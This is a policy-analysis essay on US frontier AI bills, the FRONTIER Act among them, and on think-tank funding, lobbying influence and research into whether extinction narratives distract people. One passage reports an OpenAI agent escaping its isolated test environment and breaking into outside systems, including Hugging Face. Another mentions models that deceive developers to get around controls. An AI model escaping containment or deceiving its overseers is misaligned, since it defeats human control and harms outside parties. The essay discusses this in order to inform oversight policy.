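| Check that a company follows its framework | Licensed verifier, for large developers | Independent auditor, every year, for large developers |
| Check that the framework is good enough | Licensed verifier, for large developers | Licensed verifier, for very large developers only |
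| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency power | None | Commerce may restrict or suspend a model |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws blocked | Laws specifically regulating AI model development, for three years | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

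The emergency power is the largest addition. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding of danger. The company can demand a rapid hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

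This goes well beyond April's "voluntary" approach, but it also protects companies. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had no comparable hearing over Fable 5. But officials might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government.

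An accident that month helped the sponsors make their case. During a test, an OpenAI agent using two of the company's models escaped its isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

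The bipartisan FRONTIER Act keeps loss of control on the list of incidents that companies must report. It adds cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said she wanted companies to disclose such incidents because of an escape from a developer's testing environment the same week as the announcement (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). In 2015 Atkinson had scolded panelists for discussing such possibilities in front of policymakers.

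The escape showed that a model could get out of a test and into other companies' computers, which made loss of control much harder to dismiss as science fiction. It does not show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, since the safeguards were off and nobody was reported hurt.

Many critics of the June draft preferred the new bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". ARI, which had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (ARI, 2026).

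The July bill's narrower preemption created a new problem, however. Under the June draft, the block on state laws and the main federal duties would both have ended after three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online essay, warned that nothing in the July bill ties the block to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own. The essay proposed adding one sentence to link them, and the sponsors would give up little by agreeing if they really intended to trade preemption for federal rules.

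### The institutes respond

ITIF's Center for Data Innovation supported the central parts of the June draft. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado called it "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a national AI framework. She listed transparency rules, audits by licensed verifiers and a single federal standard as "the right building blocks". She also wanted stronger independent reviews, a computing threshold that could change with the technology, and preemption that took account of states' concerns.

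Two years earlier, Castro had signed a petition for a veto of SB 1047, which also required published safety plans and independent audits. He objected partly because he thought California should leave AI to Congress, and that objection doesn't apply to a federal bill. But he had also said that SB 1047's safety measures lacked an evidence-based foundation. The center's support for licensed verifiers therefore reflects a change in what it considers reasonable regulation, as well as a preference for federal over state regulation.

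The Foundation for American Innovation published the strongest endorsement, King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supported both the licensed verifiers and a federal power to stop a dangerous model. King liked that the bill set no detailed technical standards, because they would soon be out of date. Verifiers would compete for business and could lose their licenses for poor work. He traced the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

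A developer might want a lenient verifier, so King was too confident about competition when he argued that no developer would want a slow or incompetent one. The threat of losing a license helps only if officials can recognize poor work before a disaster. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

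King also found two flaws in the definitions. First, a company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as "very large," so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but not yet sold anything would be neither "very large" nor "large." Second, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power. He proposed letting officials lower the threshold and adding tests of what models can do. Governor Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047.

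King's position differs sharply from the foundation's April article, which favored purely voluntary testing, because he supported mandatory outside assessment and an emergency power to suspend a model. The two positions partly overlap. The April article also supported giving government the ability to evaluate frontier models and described the White House framework as incomplete on company transparency, while King still wanted CAISI to measure models rather than regulate them. He did not address the April article's warning about sharing sensitive material, although verifiers with deep access to a company would also be targets for spies. The foundation lets its staff disagree, so this may be a difference between authors more than a change of mind.

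Jung, at TechFreedom, judged the June draft mainly as a deal on preemption. He described its three-year limit and its exemptions for general laws as concessions, and he predicted that states would continue to regulate because Congress was deadlocked. In his article, he specified which state laws the bill might block, but he said very little about audits or catastrophic risk and did not explain what the bill would require of Anthropic or OpenAI.

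Thierer's March article came before both House bills, and his earlier positions are mixed on what they propose. Both bills would let a Commerce Department official write rules for frontier developers, which fits poorly with the White House advice he had praised. But the FRONTIER Act contains versions of the federal oversight, transparency requirements and preemption he suggested in September 2025.

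Chilson's public position also changed little. Neither the January letter nor his remark about the pace of new models required him to judge how dangerous the models were.

The Institute for Progress had less reason to change, because it had promised at its launch to safeguard humanity's future as well as speed up progress. Its August recommendations on AI that automates AI research fit that promise.

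### Belief, bargain or new staff

The package was plainly a compromise between Obernolte, who wanted preemption, and Trahan, who wanted regulation. The institutes' motives are harder to establish, because they could support it for different reasons.

The bargain fits TechFreedom best. It also explains part of ITIF's response, since a single federal standard was one of Maldonado's building blocks. But she asked the sponsors to consider states' concerns about the scope and duration of preemption. If ITIF had accepted audits only to get rid of state laws, it would more likely have asked for broader and longer preemption.

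New staff may explain some of this. ITIF (2026) announced Maldonado's appointment on 1 June, three days before the draft appeared. She had just retired from the Virginia House of Delegates, where she founded a technology caucus, and had helped lead a national group of state legislators working on AI, so it isn't surprising that she mentioned states' concerns. But her arrival doesn't explain the whole change. Castro, who co-wrote the 2019 attack on the precautionary principle, had become president in May, and his organization chose to hire her and publish the statement. Omaar had also moved away from calling the danger "nonsense" in 2023, well before Mythos or Maldonado's arrival.

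King's article shows the clearest change of belief. He wrote that neither companies nor the government were prepared to deal with the dangers of frontier AI alone, and he called the lack of federal oversight unsustainable. He also praised the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption, which suggests that preemption was not his main reason for supporting it. Maldonado's statement is weaker evidence of belief. She endorsed safeguards against catastrophe without estimating how likely one was, and asked for transparency about more than AI's "most dramatic failure modes".

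The institutes may also have changed their view of the alternatives to a federal law. After the Fable order, rejecting such a law no longer meant that developers would be left alone. That is a good reason for an innovation institute to prefer a law with deadlines, hearings and limits on officials, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction. King did not mention the episode, so this motive is plausible but undocumented.

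There is little sign that the institutes designed the House bills. The most distinctive borrowed text in the June draft came from California's SB 53, a law the institutes' allies had criticized. ITIF asked for a flexible computing threshold before the FRONTIER Act, but the June draft had already told CAISI to recommend updates to the draft's definitions, and the FRONTIER Act let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Protests from state legislators, unions and safety groups explain the narrower preemption better than ITIF's brief, polite comment does.

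The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A bill that set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws would make it easier to test whether the institutes support audits because they fear what frontier models can do or accepted them to get a single national standard. Only institutes with the first motive would still have much reason to want audits under such a law.

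## Funding, access and evidence of influence

An institute's donors may also explain its positions, apart from its beliefs and its bargaining over state laws. American nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so outsiders learn about funding mainly from what each institute chooses to publish and what foundations report about their own grants.

### Who funds the institutes

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Of its 61 entries, 55 are companies or trade associations, five are foundations and one is "Anonymous". The companies include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, is also listed, although Musk was one of the "alarmists" who won ITIF's Luddite Award.

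The donor list has no amounts, so a company that gave $11,000 looks the same as one that gave $1 million. Readers also cannot tell whether the anonymous donor is a company. Brookings, by contrast, refuses anonymity to corporations and governments, according to its *Donor guidelines*. According to the World Economic Forum's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, ITIF has an internal code of ethics that includes "independence from external direction or bias". Outsiders can test that promise only by comparing what ITIF publishes with what its donors want.

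ITIF's donors have taken different positions on frontier AI rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while Google and Meta had opposed the earlier SB 1047, so ITIF could hardly please them all.

R Street discloses less about its donors. The R Street Institute's *About R Street* links to the institute's tax filings for 2012 to 2024 and states that it accepts no government funding, but does not list donors. The public version of a charity's tax filing gives its income but not its donors' names. Foundations must report the grants they make, so their filings show some of R Street's funding sources. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a page compiled from such filings, records $28.3 million from 58 grantmakers between 2018 and 2025. The Hewlett Foundation gave the most, $7.1 million.

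Those grants do not look like payment for opposing AI laws. In *R Street Institute*, the Hewlett Foundation describes a $1.5 million grant from 2020 as support for a project on how Congress operates. The Carnegie Corporation, in a document also titled *R Street Institute*, emphasizes election reform in describing a grant from June 2025. But both foundations labeled their grants general support, and money for one program can free other money for another.

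Foundation grants are only part of R Street's income. According to InfluenceWatch, left-leaning foundations supplied 26 percent of R Street's contributions and grants between 2012 and 2017, and 71 percent of its foundation support. These figures imply that foundations supplied about 37 percent of all contributions and grants. The rest came from donors whose gifts do not appear in foundations' filings.

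The Mercatus Center breaks down its funding by type of donor but does not name the donors. It says 58 percent of its support comes from foundations, 40 percent from individuals and 2 percent from businesses, with none from government or George Mason University. The encyclopedia entry *Mercatus Center* gives the same percentages for 2011, so they are probably long out of date.

The 2 percent from businesses may also understate business influence, because a company's owner can give through a foundation. SourceWatch's *Mercatus Center*, an entry on a site that campaigns against corporate influence, reports that the Charles G. Koch Foundation gave the center $8.8 million between 2002 and 2012. Between 2010 and 2012, another $5.5 million came from DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund, which pass on other people's gifts. Fink, who founded Mercatus, also became president of a Koch foundation and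 head of Koch Industries' lobbying in Washington. These gifts predate the argument over superintelligence, so they are better evidence of the center's general commitment to free markets than of anyone's plans for AI.

Mercatus says its scholars choose their own projects and do no "research for hire". If it follows that policy, donors cannot dictate its scholars' conclusions, but donors who favor free markets have no need to, because the scholars already share that view.

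The University of Utah describes the Abundance Institute as an independent nonprofit affiliated with the university. This description gives the institute's legal status but not its income, and it is no reason to trust or distrust the institute's work on AI.

### Who funds the people who warn

Some groups that warn of catastrophe also have very rich donors, so the innovation-policy institutes are not simply the rich side of the debate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites a 2024 Politico article about a $665 million cryptocurrency "war chest" at the Future of Life Institute. That is more than twenty times the recorded foundation grants to R Street over eight years, although R Street has other income. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues had also put Open Philanthropy's spending in this area at nearly half a billion dollars.

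Encode AI, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, has pressed states to regulate AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, Revanur said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. According to the article, Encode AI and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, helped drive disputes between the Trump administration and the Republican states of Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

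A Republican legislator might reasonably want to know about Omidyar's politics, but they do not determine whether a transparency rule would work, just as Meta's donation to ITIF does not determine whether an audit would.

### What money can change

Mueller's estimate that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion was wrong, and his later complaint that the Act defined AI too broadly was reasonable, regardless of who funded either. Skepticism that Baum called politicized can also turn out to be right.

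Russell suspected that money affected beliefs. At the Senate's forum on long-term risk in December 2023, Schumer asked all 17 participants for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. Russell told Tech Policy Press that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with "a financial interest in the matter". This was one participant's impression, and the cause could run either way, since someone who thinks AI is harmless will be more willing to invest in it.

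Omaar, representing ITIF, told Tech Policy Press that her estimate was in the same range as for other hypothetical risks, but she did not give a number.

Donors can influence a debate without changing anybody's mind by paying people who already agree with them. Those people can then write more papers, answer more requests for comment and be available to testify to committees at short notice. If donors pay economists to estimate a safety law's compliance costs but nobody pays for estimates of the harm it would prevent, legislators will see a precise cost beside a vague benefit.

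*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks use. Only 5 percent of those papers were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side. Because of this political sorting, a well-funded institute can become a main source of evidence for its own side even if the other side ignores it.

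In 2026, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation endorsed having licensed verifiers audit frontier developers, including several of its donors. The audits would cost those donors money, so the endorsement is some evidence of independence. However, large companies also wanted the single federal standard that came with the audits, which weakens that evidence.

### Who gets to speak

Leach classified the witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In all, 21 people testified. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses, whom Leach's appendix divides as follows:

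| Category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Both academia and technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 3 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

None of them represented an innovation-policy institute. (Leach's main text gives industry ten of 16 participants, which does not fit the total of 21, so the appendix is the better guide.)

The senators heard much of the institutes' case anyway. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". R Street's coalition made nearly the same argument against SB 1047 the following year. Rijul Gupta, who ran the start-up DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven approach with Europe's and China's, and warned against China's. Blumenthal, the chairman, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to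 happen."

Companies were making these arguments directly, which makes it harder to credit the institutes when a senator repeats one. But Leach covered only one subcommittee, in a Senate under Democratic control. House Republicans invited Thierer and Chilson to several hearings in 2025, and a count of those hearings would look very different. Leach also sorted the testimony into themes, which requires judgment, and did not measure whether any witness changed a senator's mind.

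Companies were prominent at Schumer's forums too. Tech Policy Press counted 108 attendees at the first six, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Its civil-society category includes think tanks, labor unions and civil-rights groups, which often disagree, so the total doesn't measure how well each was represented. The final forum, on national security, was more lopsided, with only two civil-society groups and one union among its 21 participants.

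Few of the guests came from innovation-policy institutes, but their small number may understate the value of attending. Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso, estimated that about 80 congressional staff members were taking notes at his session (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). An institute with one representative in the room could reach dozens of the people who write the bills.

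Anyone can answer a federal request for comment. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, and analyzed 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and supplementary material. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group, but in comments of the same length, civil-society groups gave 2.3 times as many citations as businesses did, and trade associations gave 1.7 times as many.

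Tran and colleagues examined how often commenters cited their own work, a common habit among think tanks and one that Chilson followed in his 2025 testimony. More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 included civil-society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. The analysis did not count think tanks separately.

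A comment that cites many sources may still be wrong, and officials may not follow it. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies sometimes cite comments to show a court that they considered them. A mention in an official document therefore proves that somebody read an institute's filing, but not that the filing changed the rule.

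### Counting "capture" in the news

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests instead of the public's. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented in June 2026, lists 27 ways AI companies might achieve this, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies". The researchers found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

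Birhane and colleagues also recorded the stories people told to justify such influence. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15. Both are familiar from ITIF and R Street, but the study was about companies and governments. It did not separate think tanks from other speakers, so its figures cannot be used to measure how often a think tank started or spread either story.

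The sample of 100 articles also combined two sets chosen in different ways. Birhane and colleagues selected 75 Reuters articles from the time of four events: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They drew the other 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum because the articles concerned regulation and the capture of public debate. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* incorrectly describes all the articles as coming from the time of the four events.

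Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own articles and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 24 percent and 13 percent, respectively. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage. However, Birhane and colleagues kept only articles with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" or "regulation" in the headline, which probably favored stories about companies.

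Two people separately labeled each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. The initial differences suggest that another team might have reached quite different counts.

News coverage is a poor record of influence. Reuters will report a chief executive's speech about red tape, but its reporters will seldom know about a private briefing for a senator's staff. Birhane and colleagues also counted the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a justification for capture without testing whether it was true of the rule in question. The EU cost study's figures for small companies suggest that the claim is sometimes true. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not show whether such claims caused any regulatory decision.

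Birhane's research group also has donors with an interest in the subject, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative. The mixed sample and the disagreements over labels are much better reasons for caution than the funding.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Bender and others argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype prevents people from dealing with current harms. Both steps need evidence. For example, ChatGPT, rather than talk of extinction, could have caused the rise in investment, which could then have made people worry about extinction.

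In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except 1,500 in the second experiment, who were British. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

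Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious they would be. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
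|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
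| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the results do not show that they consistently worried less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it may have been chance.

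This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but much weaker evidence about Congress. A survey respondent can give high ratings to both bias and extinction, but a committee that spends a day on one cannot spend that day on the other. The participants also read only a few short items and answered immediately, while officials hear these arguments for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise notes that the experiments do not show how institutions allocate money, expertise and regulatory attention.

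Hoes and Gilardi found that participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even when they had just read about extinction.

### Election money, new models and public opinion

Since 2025, the AI industry has put far more money into elections than most think tanks have in their known budgets. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Silicon Valley investors in giving $100 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the committee planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. It also set up Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, to run ads supporting federal instead of state regulation.

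In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, which supports candidates who favor transparency and child-safety rules for AI. Anthropic therefore donates to both ITIF and a campaign for some of the regulation that innovation-policy institutes have often resisted.

This spending is a serious alternative to think-tank influence as an explanation for the renewed push to override state laws, because a legislator may fear a hostile advertising campaign more than a critical report. It cannot explain the House moratorium, because Leading the Future's backers announced the group in August 2025, after the Senate had removed the provision. The money did not guarantee success afterward either, since House leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill that December, months after the group had made its plans public.

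New models have changed officials' positions more visibly than think-tank papers have. Trahan cited Mythos and Houchin cited an escaped model when they explained their positions on the House bills. Both named a specific event, and the timing fits, though politicians may choose flattering explanations for their decisions. No legislator has given comparable credit to a paper from an innovation-policy institute in any of the episodes since 2015.

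Polls mostly show public support for AI regulation. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 percent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The Secure AI Project, which was promoting a Utah bill on severe AI risks and child protection (HB 286), said 91 percent of both Republicans and Democrats favored it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. People tend to support a safety rule when nobody mentions its cost, and they may not care enough about it to change their vote.

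Campaigners have begun to doubt that extinction is the best subject for winning public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction. They work for organizations that want the public more involved in AI policy, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. The campaign against the moratorium fits their conclusion, since it succeeded with little mention of extinction. The technopanic argument, which was mainly about people who feared the end of the world, was therefore a poor answer to that campaign.
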